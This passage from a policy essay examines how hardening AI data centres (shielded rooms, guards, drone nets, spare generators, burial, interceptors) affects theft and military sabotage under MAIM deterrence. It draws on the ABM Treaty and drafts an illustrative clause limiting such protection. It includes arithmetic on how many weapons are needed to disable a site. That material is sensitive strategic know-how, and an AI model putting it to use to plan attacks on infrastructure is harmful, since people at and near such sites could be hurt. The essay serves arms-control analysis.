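Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the project's cost and schedule. G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, said work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details. The 1-gigawatt first phase is likely to stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened that phase in a video that included a map of its supposed location.

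The UAE wants this protection because of Iran, not MAIM. A government can't harden a site against only one enemy, but it can choose how strong an enemy to prepare for. Jamming equipment and thicker concrete might defeat most Iranian drones and still leave the site open to a superpower's best missiles. Putting the halls inside a mountain would make an attack harder for any enemy. Apart from dispersal, the measures that the sources called likely are the ones that would do least to stop a superpower.

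Dispersal would also affect theft. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. If its data centres were spread across the country, its American partners would have to guard those chips, and any models running on them, in many more places.

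## Guards, shielded rooms, drone defence and spare power

Burial, blast walls, air defence and dispersal do little or nothing to stop theft, so a government that wants sites to stay vulnerable to attack can object to all of them on that ground. Guards, shielded rooms, drone nets and backup generators are harder to object to, because an owner can honestly want each of them for reasons unrelated to a rival's missiles. But each also makes a site harder to attack, and how much harder usually depends on one or two design choices.

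### Shielded rooms

Under the draft SL5 standard, any system with network access to protected weights must sit in a room that follows ICD 705. The American government calls such a room a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) lists the rules' purposes as containing revealing signals, preventing accidental observation and detecting intruders. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) adapts the rules for military builders. It requires the room's perimeter to resist break-ins, observation and eavesdropping, and to show visible traces of secret entry. Neither document lists blast protection, and the Pentagon covers terrorist attacks on buildings in a separate standard.

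The standard SCIF wall is light, with three layers of five-eighths-inch wallboard on metal or wooden studs and sound insulation between the studs. If staff leave secrets outside safes and the room has no outer layers of security, the wall also needs steel mesh or half-inch plywood. This reinforcement would delay a burglar with a saw but would not protect the room from a bomb.

The room also has to keep signals from escaping. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves and disturbs the current in nearby wires, and an eavesdropper may be able to use these to work out what a machine is processing. TEMPEST is the American government's name for the study and control of such leaks. Typical countermeasures are foil in the walls, filters on power lines, and a gap between equipment that handles secrets and equipment that doesn't. For weight enclaves, Thiergart and colleagues add shielded racks,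 which block signals at the machines.

These leaks threaten encryption keys far more than weights. An eavesdropper who could recover one bit per second would have a 256-bit key in just over four minutes, but would need about 500,000 years to copy a 2-terabyte model. Shielding therefore protects the weights mainly by protecting the keys.

A shielded room does very little to hinder an attack on a data centre, since an attacker would need just as many missiles. Metal shielding weakens radio signals entering the room as well as those leaving it, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center also recommends it where outside interference could disturb the equipment. It would probably reduce the effect of a weapon that disables electronics with a burst of radio energy, which is one of the less deadly ways to stop a data centre.

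The ICD 705 rules describe one kind of room that could help in a strike, a vault with walls, floor and ceiling of welded steel plate or of reinforced concrete at least eight inches thick. That much concrete around a whole data hall would probably stop flying fragments and the charge of a small drone. But the rules don't require a vault inside the United States, even for open storage, where staff leave secrets out, so an American developer couldn't cite them as its reason for building vault walls. The Pentagon's summary calls for a vault only abroad, for open storage in countries with the highest threat rating.

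The government's rules require builders who exceed the standard to get a waiver, which would leave a useful record. But builders may reuse existing brick or concrete walls, and the Department of Defense doesn't expect a waiver for walls that are thicker for ordinary reasons such as height or insulation. Under the SL5 draft, developers certify their own rooms, so nobody outside the company would have to see a waiver. An owner might also overbuild by mistake. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, reports growing confusion in the industry over what the rules require.

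In large buildings, the Pentagon recommends putting the most secure area in the centre, on an upper floor or in the basement. All three keep it away from visitors, so an owner could choose any of them without losing secrecy, but only the basement adds much protection against a strike. Using a basement is a bigger undertaking for a data centre than for an office, because it means burying a hall that covers about 100,000 square feet on average, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

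### Guards, fences and vehicle barriers

The SL5 draft requires anyone entering a secure room to pass through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that admits one person at a time. At least two people with the highest clearance must be in the room whenever it is occupied. Sensors cover the entrances and the interior, and guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secrets are in the open, or within 15 if they are locked in approved containers.

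Guards who respond that quickly can stop some thefts. An intruder who reaches a machine holding decrypted weights and copies them to a drive at 2 gigabytes per second needs about 17 minutes to take a 2-terabyte model. Guards would interrupt that theft easily if they arrived within five minutes, but only barely if they took 15. If the machine holds a compressed copy a quarter of that size, the thief needs only about four minutes. Guards therefore can't replace encryption, and they are much more effective if an outer fence raises the alarm before the intruder reaches the building.

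Someone who wants to wreck the machines needs less time than a thief and doesn't have to carry anything out. Alarms inside the room may therefore go off too late to stop a raid, so the site relies mainly on its fence and outer patrols. Vehicle barriers keep a car bomb at a distance, so its blast is weaker when it reaches the building. These measures protect against raids and car bombs, but not against missiles, which fly over them.

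The American rules let an owner substitute outer layers of security for heavier walls, an approach called security in depth. The layer can be a fenced compound with controlled gates, a building with its own access controls, alarmed offices around the room, or a military base with a response force. With at least one of these, even a room where secrets are kept in the open needs only the plain wallboard wall, and the official who approves the room may extend the response time to 15 minutes. A developer can therefore meet the standard with guards and fences without strengthening the building, which anyone who wants sites to remain vulnerable to attack should prefer to concrete walls.

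Whether guards help shield a site from attack depends on their equipment. Rifles and patrol cars don't affect a missile strike, but a guard force with long-range radar and anti-aircraft missiles functions as an air defence unit.

### Small-drone defence

In early 2026 a Pentagon body that coordinates defence against drones published a three-page guide, Joint Interagency Task Force 401's *Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure*. Its starting point is that fences and checkpoints work against people who need to get in, while a drone's operator can watch or attack a site from outside. It recommends three kinds of measure:

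- **Harden:** put nets, tensioned cables or wire mesh over vulnerable equipment, or build concrete walls and reinforced roofs around it.
- **Obscure:** block the view with screens, clutter and decoys. One photograph shows tents over a data centre's backup generators.
- **Perimeter:** patrol the surrounding area for drone operators, who usually work from one to three miles away.

A drone could help a thief by filming through a window, recording staff routines, or carrying a radio receiver closer than guards would let a person get. At an SL5 site the machines are in windowless, shielded rooms, so a thief would learn little from a drone that helps to steal weights. Nets and screens therefore protect only slightly against theft there. They help more at an ordinary data centre, but shielding and blinds would address the problem more directly.

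The effect of these measures on attackers depends on the weapon. Suppose a small drone has a 30% chance of knocking out a site's outdoor cooling equipment, and a net stops 80% of such drones. By the formula from the worked example, an attacker who wants a 95% chance of success needs nine drones without the net and 49 with it. An attacker whose missiles each have an 80% chance of disabling the hall needs two, with or without the net.

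Missile interceptors are a different kind of equipment from nets, but there are other defences between the two. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the task force, told reporters that government buyers would be able to get a $10,000 radar, a $1,000 drone that rams other drones, or a fishing net from the same marketplace, according to TWZ's *Hardened Structures, Nets For Drone Defense Front And Center*. A ramming drone would have almost no chance against a ballistic missile. Long-range attack drones like those Iran sent against Amazon's sites are larger and faster than hobby drones but much slower than missiles, so a ramming drone might have some chance against them.

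Nets have limits even against drones. Russia has tried nets, metal barriers and smoke screens at important sites. In a leaked document, the oil company Rosneft conceded that many such defences could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*).

Of the defences in the Pentagon's guide, concrete walls and roofs are the most likely to hinder a major power, though they wouldn't stop its heaviest weapons. General Kenneth Wilsbach, now chief of staff of the US Air Force, pointed out in 2023 that American 2,000-pound bombs had gone through the roofs of Iraq's hardened aircraft shelters. But TWZ notes that even a structure that only stops shrapnel is useful against missiles that scatter small bombs over a wide area. A concrete roof over the generators, unlike a net, would therefore force an attacker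 to use more or heavier weapons.

Nets can still deprive a great power of a limited way to attack, because states use small drones too. In 2025 Ukraine covertly attacked several Russian air bases with quadcopters. A government that wanted to interrupt an AI project without a missile strike might prefer a few small drones, since they do limited damage and are easier to deny. If nets and patrols rule that out, the government is left with larger weapons. Theft protection creates the same problem when it blocks cyber sabotage.

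### Spare power and cooling

The Pentagon's guidance for secure rooms treats generators, batteries and extra chillers as ways to keep important work going through bad weather, earthquakes and faults. The commander responsible for the work decides how much of this equipment is necessary. The guidance also recommends keeping utilities outside the secure area, so a building designed only to stop theft would tend to have its power and cooling equipment outside the strongest walls.

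Spare power protects weights in only one small way. Batteries inside the secure room smooth the current, which the Department of Defense says may remove the need to filter revealing signals out of the power lines. The batteries that carry the load until the generators start are enough for this.

For some critical operations, the Pentagon's guidance calls for one more unit than the work needs, so a site that needs two generators has three. A large data centre might need more than one spare, but ordinary faults justify only a few. Suppose a site needs 20 generators and each independently has a 2% chance of failing to start.

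| Generators installed | Chance that at least 20 start | Left if an attack destroys half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 10 |
| 21 | 93% | 10 or 11 |
| 22 | 99.1% | 11 |
| 23 | 99.9% | 11 or 12 |
| 40 | Almost 100% | 20 |

An owner worried about faults has little reason to install more than 23 generators, but one who expects to lose half of the generators in an attack needs about 40. Similarly, a few days' fuel covers most power cuts, and storing several months' supply makes sense mainly for an owner who expects someone to destroy the power station.

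The layout of the equipment can also help show what it is for. The Pentagon counts two power supplies as redundant only if they come from separate utilities and don't run along the same route. This keeps a digging accident from cutting both, and it also forces an attacker to hit two places. Generators in one open yard are enough for ordinary faults, so an owner who spreads them across several protected yards is probably planning for an attack. Tents like those in the Pentagon's photograph are harder to interpret because they also hide the generators from a rival's satellites.

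A large reserve of power could make a strike more destructive. Attacking a site's power supply stops the work but leaves the chips intact and probably kills fewer people than attacking the data hall. If the site can run for months on its own generators, a rival has to destroy those as well or attack the hall instead. Anyone who wants MAIM to work with as little violence as possible therefore has reason to care about the size of the reserve.

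### Where the site stands

Like Delaney, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends putting large AI data centres in remote places to spare civilians, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. Remote sites also make the threat of a strike more believable, since a government would hesitate less if few people were likely to die.

Remote land is also easier to guard. If drone operators can work from up to three miles away, guards have to watch a circle of about 28 square miles. In a city with 10,000 people per square mile, about 280,000 people would live in that circle. On empty land, patrols can check every parked car for people flying drones or listening for signals. Neither remoteness nor patrols can stop a missile, so a remote civilian site serves both aims of MAIM's supporters, preventing model theft and leaving the site open to attack.

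Remoteness can have the opposite effect if the site depends on one long power line, because the owner then has a legitimate reason to want more generators. Governments that ask for remote sites should expect owners to request extra generators, and might do better to favour places with two separate power supplies.

Few sites protect against theft better than a military base. It already has fences, patrols and a response force, so it counts as security in depth. Secure rooms on bases in the United States don't normally need signal shielding beyond the separation of equipment. Base commanders also have new powers to act against drones beyond the fence.

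But an attack on a military base would also be an attack on the country's armed forces, which makes retaliation more likely. The base may also have air defence, though this is not certain. General James Hecker, then head of the US Air Force in Europe, said in 2025 that allies had given him access to many airfields but that he could protect only a few of them. A base without interceptors today could still receive them in a crisis, and its commander would not need a pretext for installing them. A rival would therefore have good reason to prefer that the site use ordinary guards on civilian land, even if they were slightly worse at catching thieves.

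### Terrorists and third countries

An owner can justify many of these measures as protection against attackers other than the great powers. Two rivals might agree to stay vulnerable to each other, but their agreement would not bind terrorists or other governments. Iran's strikes in the Gulf have shown that this threat is real, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that in October Iran's security chief again named data centres as targets if fighting resumed.

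There are threats in the United States too. Someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local data centre, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Flashpoint's *Data Center Physical Security* (2026) warns that public anger about AI is dangerous when combined with cheap drones that can carry a payload. Flashpoint sells security services, so it has an interest in the warning, but the drones are cheap. Ernst writes in *Drone Threat to Data Centers* that most American operators have no programme to deal with them.

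Some owners may soon have to protect their sites from attack. A Russian decree from August 2026 lets the government take temporary control of critical infrastructure whose operators fail to protect it, including against drones. Antoniuk reports that some data centres have already strengthened the defences around their outdoor equipment. Russia could hardly promise a rival to leave such sites open to attack while threatening to seize them from owners who did so.

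MAIM's supporters have reasons to accept part of this argument. Hendrycks and colleagues consider rogue actors too unpredictable to deter, so they want to limit what such actors can do. Keeping terrorists out also makes a government less likely to blame a rival for a terrorist attack.

Protection against a weak attacker can grow into protection against a strong one. An owner starts with a net, replaces it with a steel roof when drones improve, and later adds concrete. Each step looks like a reasonable response to terrorists. Weak attackers are also getting stronger. TWZ points out that drones costing a few thousand dollars can now make precise strikes from very far away. A rule that allowed whatever protection terrorists made necessary would therefore allow more every year.

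How serious this is depends on how easily each measure can grow.

| Measure | Change that would hinder a major power | How easily it could happen | Strength of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded rooms | Thick concrete around the whole hall | Requires rebuilding | Weak |
| Guards and barriers | Anti-aircraft missiles | Requires government help, but then takes days or weeks | Weak for a company, moderate for a state |
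| Nets and screens | Concrete roofs | Requires construction, possibly under cover of existing screens | Moderate |
| Drone interceptors | Larger interceptors and better radar | Requires new equipment and trained crews | Strong |
| Spare power and cooling | A large reserve in several places | Requires only more purchases | Strong |
| Remote site | Interceptors nearby | Requires a government decision | Moderate, and strong on a military base |

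The reply fails for guards and ordinary nets, because no number of either will stop a missile. It is strongest for spare power, where the harmless and troubling versions differ only in how many of the same machines they use. It is nearly as strong for drone interceptors. The first ones may be useless against missiles, but they bring sensors, trained crews and links to military command that would make it quicker to add serious air defence.

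The owner's argument also covers two different enemies, terrorists and third countries with missiles. The threat of terrorism justifies guards, nets, vehicle barriers and perhaps a roof over the generators, which would still leave a superpower able to destroy the site. Iran has ballistic missiles, so a Gulf state that wants to be safe from Iran has a genuine need for the interceptors and concrete that MAIM's supporters most want to limit. Few third countries could hit a data centre in the middle of the United States or China with missiles, and those that could would risk war with a nuclear power. An American or Chinese developer can therefore cite terrorism to justify light protection, but it has a much weaker case than a Gulf developer for anything heavier.

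## Where an agreed dividing line could fall

Two governments that wanted AI sites to stay vulnerable to attack would need a rule that applied whatever an owner's reasons for protecting a site, because an owner can justify almost any protection by citing terrorists or a hostile neighbour. Nobody appears to have written such a rule. The closest precedent is a Cold War treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles.

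### What has been proposed

The original MAIM proposal calls for formal understandings against fortification in a single sentence, and Hendrycks and Khoja don't say which kinds of hardening would count as a drastic escalation. They think a minimal version of MAIM doesn't need new treaties, while a more stable one would include verification and enforcement. Barnett and Scher raise an international ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines only as a question for researchers. No government seems to have drafted terms for such an agreement.

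*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed draft treaty to halt dangerous AI development, led by the United States and China. Each country would have to move all but its smallest groups of AI chips into declared sites, partly because concentrated chips are easier to watch and, if a country breaks the agreement, easier to disable. Yet the article on consolidation does not limit burial, blast walls or air defence at those sites, any of which would make the chips harder to disable.

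Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work with some ambiguity, and point out that much of the law relies on words like "reasonable", while tax law, which avoids such words, is fragile. That is a fair point about threats, because a rival who doesn't know exactly where the limit is may stay well away from it. It is less convincing for buildings, because an owner needs to know before building whether a foreign government will treat the roof as a reason to attack.

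The politics are unfavourable too. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of computing a national security priority, because government and infrastructure increasingly run on AI. A promise to leave data centres exposed would conflict with that priority.

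### The 1972 treaty

In the late 1960s many American officials believed that neither superpower would limit its nuclear missiles if the other could shoot them down, because each would build more to get through the other's defences. The two governments therefore limited defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, whose text is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*.

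Each side promised not to defend its whole territory, but it could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missile silos. Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometres and hold up to 100 interceptors on 100 launchers. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they couldn't grow into a regional defence.

A protocol signed in 1974 cut each country's allowance to one missile defence area. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States kept its defence of the silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Each could switch areas once, after giving notice. The American system has been inactive since 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1974).

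These limits would have had little effect if either side could have expanded its defences quickly, so the treaty also banned mobile launchers, launchers that could fire several interceptors at once, and equipment for rapid reloading. Interceptors under construction or in storage also counted toward the limits. An agreement about data centres would need similar rules for mobile air defence.

Article VI dealt with weapons outside the treaty. Both sides had anti-aircraft missiles, and negotiators worried that engineers might improve them step by step until they could stop nuclear missiles. Each side therefore promised not to give other missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and not to test them in that role. An AI agreement would face the same problem if owners gradually replaced drone nets with concrete roofs.

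### The speed line of 1997

Article VI had a gap because the treaty didn't define a "strategic" missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* traces the problem to a Soviet submarine missile that a companion agreement had counted as strategic, though its range was only 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s some regional (or "theatre") missiles had much longer ranges, such as China's CSS-2 at 3,500 kilometres. A defence against the CSS-2 could arguably have broken the treaty even if it was nearly useless against an intercontinental missile.

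The United States wanted such defences, especially after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. It proposed a line based on speed, which largely determines how far a ballistic missile flies. A missile needs about 5 kilometres per second to travel 3,500 kilometres and about 7 to travel 10,000. Under the proposal, the treaty would cover a defence only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second.

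Russia feared that the Americans would turn regional defences against Russian missiles, so it wanted to judge a system by what it might be able to do, whether or not anyone had tested it. It proposed a limit of 3 kilometres per second on interceptors as well as targets, and restrictions on how many defences each side could deploy and where. A faster interceptor protects more ground. At 4.5 kilometres per second, it travels 1.5 times as far in the same time as it would at 3, so it might cover up to 2.25 times the area.

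Both governments knew which American projects the speed limits would restrict. The army's main new interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 kilometres per second, just inside Russia's limit, but two navy designs reached between 4 and 4.8. The September 1997 settlement divided regional defences at 3 kilometres per second. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covers the slower interceptors, and its *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covers the faster ones.

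| Rule | Interceptors up to 3 km/s | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed of test targets | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Longest range of test targets | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Basing in space | Counts as faster, whatever the speed | Banned |
| Compliance with the ABM Treaty | Automatic if tests stay within the limits | Each government judges its own systems |

The Congressional Research Service explains that the figure of 3 kilometres per second only determined which set of rules applied, though some American critics took it for a speed limit. Russia failed to get limits on numbers and locations, and settled for principles. Regional defences would not be for use against the other side, would pose no "realistic threat" to its nuclear forces, and would match the scale of the regional missile threat.

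The arguments continued after the signing. Some members of Congress thought the statements allowed too much defence. Others feared that American officials would weaken their own designs to avoid disputes with Moscow. Some Russian observers thought the United States would need Russia's agreement to deploy a fast interceptor, but the Clinton administration denied this. By April 2000 the administration still hadn't sent the statements to the Senate for approval.

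### The American withdrawal

The ABM Treaty let either side leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001. His administration blamed terrorists and "rogue states", not Russia, in the announcement and diplomatic notes included in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*. Bush (2002) confirmed the withdrawal on 13 June in *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

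Acton (2021) argues in *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that the United States could have defended itself against North Korea without leaving the treaty. The treaty allowed 100 interceptors in North Dakota, which he thinks would have worked about as well as the 44 that the United States later put in Alaska and California. The later interceptors had hit their targets in 11 of 19 tests, under conditions much easier than a real attack.

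Acton also blames the withdrawal for new arms races. In 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to it, including a glider that flies at more than five times the speed of sound. But Russia first tested the glider in about 2004, so its engineers had probably started work before the treaty ended, and the withdrawal can't be the whole explanation.

The withdrawal is a bad sign for any agreement to leave data centres exposed, because a threat from third parties was enough to end a limit between the two main rivals. The pressure to build defences would be stronger now, since Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres this year, whereas no rogue state had fired a long-range missile at the United States by 2001. Doing without defences was also the hardest part of strategic arms control to sell in the 1960s, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Belated Consequences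 of Killing the ABM Treaty* (2018).

Six months' notice would also give a rival more warning of some defences at AI sites than of others. Burying a data centre takes years, so a rival would see most of the work happen after the notice expired, but a government could have missile batteries ready to move in on the first day after it expired.

### Lines based on purpose or on a list

A rule based on stated purpose would ban any measure that an owner says is meant to protect a site from the other party. The UAE could keep its whole redesign, because the redesign is a response to Iran. An American company could bury a data hall and call the work protection against spies. The rule would mainly catch candid owners. A company that said its nets were meant to stop Chinese drones would have to remove them, while one that said it feared terrorists could keep the same nets.

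The ABM Treaty used purpose more carefully. It counted an interceptor if it was built and deployed for the banned role or if its type had been tested in that role, so a country that had run such tests couldn't exempt the interceptor by claiming another purpose.

A list of banned measures avoids arguments about motive. It might ban burial, blast-resistant walls and roofs, missile interceptors and spreading one project over several sites. That would stop most of the UAE's changes but still allow guards, shielded rooms and nets. But a list works badly for differences of degree. Banning generators would keep an owner from preparing for an ordinary power cut, while allowing them would let the owner store a year's worth of fuel.

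Lists also miss measures that nobody foresaw. A ban on bunkers would not cover data centres on the seabed, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that others have already suggested using them to evade AI agreements. It is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale that frontier training needs. The ABM negotiators partly addressed the problem of unforeseen measures by agreeing in advance to discuss any defence based on new physical principles.

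### Thresholds

A threshold permits a measure up to a certain strength. Two governments would do better to base it on something an outsider can measure, such as the thickness of a roof or the number of days that the fuel lasts. In principle, the best threshold would be the effect on an attacker. The governments could agree, for example, that a standard weapon must keep at least a 60% chance of disabling a data hall, so that four weapons would be enough for a 95% chance of success. But to apply that rule, they would have to tell each other how accurate and powerful their missiles are.

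Roofs should be easier to regulate than interceptors were. Much of the dispute in the 1990s was about whether a system had abilities that its tests hadn't shown, whereas the thickness of a concrete slab can be measured directly.

A line for air defence is harder to draw, and the 1997 numbers wouldn't work because they separated regional ballistic missiles from intercontinental ones. A great power that wanted to disable a data centre might well use cruise missiles or aircraft, which are slower than either, and an interceptor that was legal under the 1997 rules might stop many of them. The line for AI sites would have to be much lower, between weapons that can stop only small drones and weapons that can stop cruise missiles. Iran's long-range attack drones are hard to place, because a defence that reliably stops them may also stop a slow cruise missile.

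A project can stay within a separate threshold for each measure and still be well protected. Suppose a permitted roof lowers the chance that one weapon disables a hall from 80% to 60%, a permitted short-range defence stops a quarter of incoming weapons, and the owner uses three equal sites. Although each measure looks modest, together they raise the number of weapons an attacker needs from two to 21.

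### The largest sites, or a quota

A rule could apply only to the sites that matter most for MAIM. Scher and colleagues measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. They think data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. Their draft covers anything above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. That threshold may suit a halt on AI development, but a ban on hardening at that level would stop a hospital from putting a modest server room in its basement.

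A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about 140 megawatts if each chip and its share of the cooling use 1.4 kilowatts. A rule with that threshold would cover the UAE's 1-gigawatt first phase. The UAE would have to split the other 4 gigawatts into about 29 sites to keep each one below the threshold.

An owner could still connect many small sites. Scher and colleagues treat chips in separate places as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second. In the earlier example of an intelligence recursion across five sites, each site needed to send out only 1.6 megabits per second, about 15,000 times less. Their definition also includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", which would cover the recursion, but applying it would require knowing what the sites were doing.

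A quota would let each government protect a fixed number of sites, as the 1972 ABM Treaty did. The UAE could then put its largest halls inside a mountain, provided it left the others exposed. A defended area under the treaty still left the rest of the country open to attack, which was enough for nuclear deterrence, but a quota on sites suits MAIM badly because a single defended data centre could hold an entire intelligence recursion. A quota on the defences themselves makes more sense, because a small stock of interceptors can stop a small attack and still run out during a large one.

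The table compares specific versions of the other four lines. The list version bans the measures named above. The threshold version allows up to 30 centimetres of concrete, up to a week's fuel, and weapons that can stop only small drones. The version for the largest sites allows guards, barriers and shielded rooms, but bans everything else that makes a strike harder or repairs quicker.

| Measure | Stated purpose | Banned list | Thresholds | Largest sites only |
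|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several sites instead of one | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Allowed if each is small enough |
| Missile interceptors | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Jamming equipment | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Blast-resistant concrete | Allowed | Banned | Allowed if thin | Banned |
| Backup power and cooling | Allowed | Allowed without limit | Allowed up to a limit | Banned, even for ordinary faults |
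| Underground halls | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Mountain vault for data | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Allowed if it has few AI chips |
| Shielded rooms, guards and barriers | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Nets and small-drone interceptors | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

Thresholds result in the fewest mistakes about what to ban, and they work best if they apply only to the largest projects. They still wrongly ban the data vault, which protects stored files but can't keep a project running, and dispersal needs a separate rule.

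### An illustrative clause

The clause below combines thresholds with a limit on which projects they cover, and adds a small quota of interceptors. All the numbers are placeholders.

> (1) This clause covers any AI project that uses more than 100,000 H100-equivalents for training or automated research, at one location or several working together. (2) Each party shall keep a covered project's chips, power and cooling on land, above ground and at no more than three declared locations. Roofs and walls shall be no thicker than 30 centimetres of concrete or its equivalent. (3) No party shall place a covered location and defences that can stop missiles or crewed aircraft within 50 kilometres of each other. (4) Spare generators and cooling units shall not exceed 15% of the number the project needs. Fuel stored on site shall last no more than seven days. (5) The parties may freely use encryption,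 isolated networks, staff vetting, signal shielding, guards, fences, vehicle barriers, and nets or weapons that can stop only small drones. They may protect stored data in any way. (6) A party that faces missile attack from a state outside this agreement may, after six months' notice, place up to 16 interceptors at one covered location. (7) No party shall help another state run a project that exceeds these limits. (8) A joint commission shall review the numbers every year and discuss new methods of protection.

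Several parts have precedents. The exception in paragraph 6 follows the 1997 principle that regional defences should match the regional threat. Paragraph 7 adapts the ABM Treaty's ban on transferring missile defences to other states. The distance rule in paragraph 3 would also keep projects off most military bases. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a ban on putting AI data centres at sensitive military sites as highly feasible within one to two years. The thickness limit allows the eight-inch concrete vault in the American rules for secure rooms.

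Suppose a project is built up to these limits, with three locations and a roof that lowers each weapon's chance of success to 60%. An attacker would need 15 weapons to disable it, compared with two for an ordinary project. A great power could still manage that, but the attack would be much larger than MAIM's supporters have in mind. If the clause allowed only one location, the attacker would need four weapons.

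The UAE would not be a party to an agreement between the United States and China, but paragraph 7 would apply the clause to its campus because American companies supply the chips. The UAE could keep the thinner concrete, some spare power and a mountain vault for data, but it would have to give up underground halls and most of the interceptors. The first phase would need an exemption from the distance rule because it is already close to a defended air base.

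### Attackers outside the agreement

The clause leaves owners well protected against terrorists, who mostly have to get past guards, barriers and nets, but less so against Iran. As in the earlier example, a battery of 16 interceptors can engage eight weapons. If it stops 70% of those, a great power whose weapons each have an 80% chance of disabling the hall needs nine weapons instead of two. If Iran's weapons each have only a 30% chance, Iran needs 15 instead of nine. That might discourage a warning shot, but not a country that is at war and has a large stock of missiles and drones.

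A larger quota would protect the site better against both Iran and the great power, so no number solves the problem. A Gulf state would be sensible to reject the clause. Governments that wanted such an agreement would therefore do best to keep covered projects deep inside the United States or China, where few third countries could reach them with missiles, and allow smaller data centres in the Gulf to be fortified.

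### The side with better missiles

Equal limits on buildings don't make two countries equally vulnerable. Suppose each of one side's weapons has an 80% chance of disabling an unprotected hall, and each of the other side's has a 30% chance. For at least a 95% chance of disabling the hall, the stronger side needs two weapons and the weaker side needs nine. If both countries add a roof that halves each weapon's chance, those numbers rise to six and 19.

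China would probably be the weaker side, given Delaney's doubts about its long-range conventional missiles. It would have to rely more on covert and cyber sabotage, which paragraph 5 lets American developers block. Beijing would see the clause as allowing defences against China's best methods of attack but not against America's.

The two governments could agree on unequal limits that allow thicker roofs at Chinese sites, but the US Senate would be unlikely to approve them. China might instead ask for inspections or a joint off-switch in return for accepting paragraph 5, and would have good reason to insist.

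Some Americans expect the unfairness to fall on the United States instead. An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, while the rule of law would make American companies comply. Whether China could cheat on this clause depends on how well outsiders can check compliance, and a roof should be easier to check than software.

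### Training without large sites

The whole clause depends on paragraph 1, which will steadily weaken as methods improve. If better methods triple effective computing power each year, as RAND estimated, a project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today will need about 11,000 in two years, 1,200 in four, and 15 in eight. That last figure is below the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

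The commission could lower the threshold as this happened. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change such limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, after which either the United States or China could veto the change. But a lower threshold covers many more sites. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think searches for those with fewer than 100 may become quite difficult. On those figures, the clause could control a project of fixed ability for perhaps four years.

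The clause might last longer against a state seeking dominance. Such a state needs more computing power than its rivals, however efficient everyone's methods become, so the largest projects may stay large. The clause would fail sooner if a few thousand chips were enough to start an intelligence recursion, because a government could then put them in an ordinary basement.

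## How each side could check that the line is kept

A government that left its largest AI projects exposed would want evidence that its rival had done the same. That evidence should be easier to get than under many arms control agreements, because most of what the illustrative clause restricts is large and outdoors. Excavations, thick concrete, missile launchers and new sites are all visible in satellite photographs, at least during construction. Satellites can't detect encryption, staff vetting or isolated networks, but the clause allows these without limit, so inspectors would have no reason to check them or go near the model weights.

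Spare equipment is harder to check because an owner can keep it in an ordinary warehouse far from the site. It is also hard to tell from outside whether several sites are working on one project.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that a state can use alone, such as satellites and customs records, from those that require the other state to let inspectors in. Soviet leaders long resisted on-site inspection. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, aerial photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering. The ABM Treaty relied on such methods and banned deliberate concealment that impeded them. An AI agreement would need a similar ban, with exceptions for coverings such as the screens and tents that the Pentagon recommends putting over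 equipment in its advice on drones.

### Satellite images during groundwork

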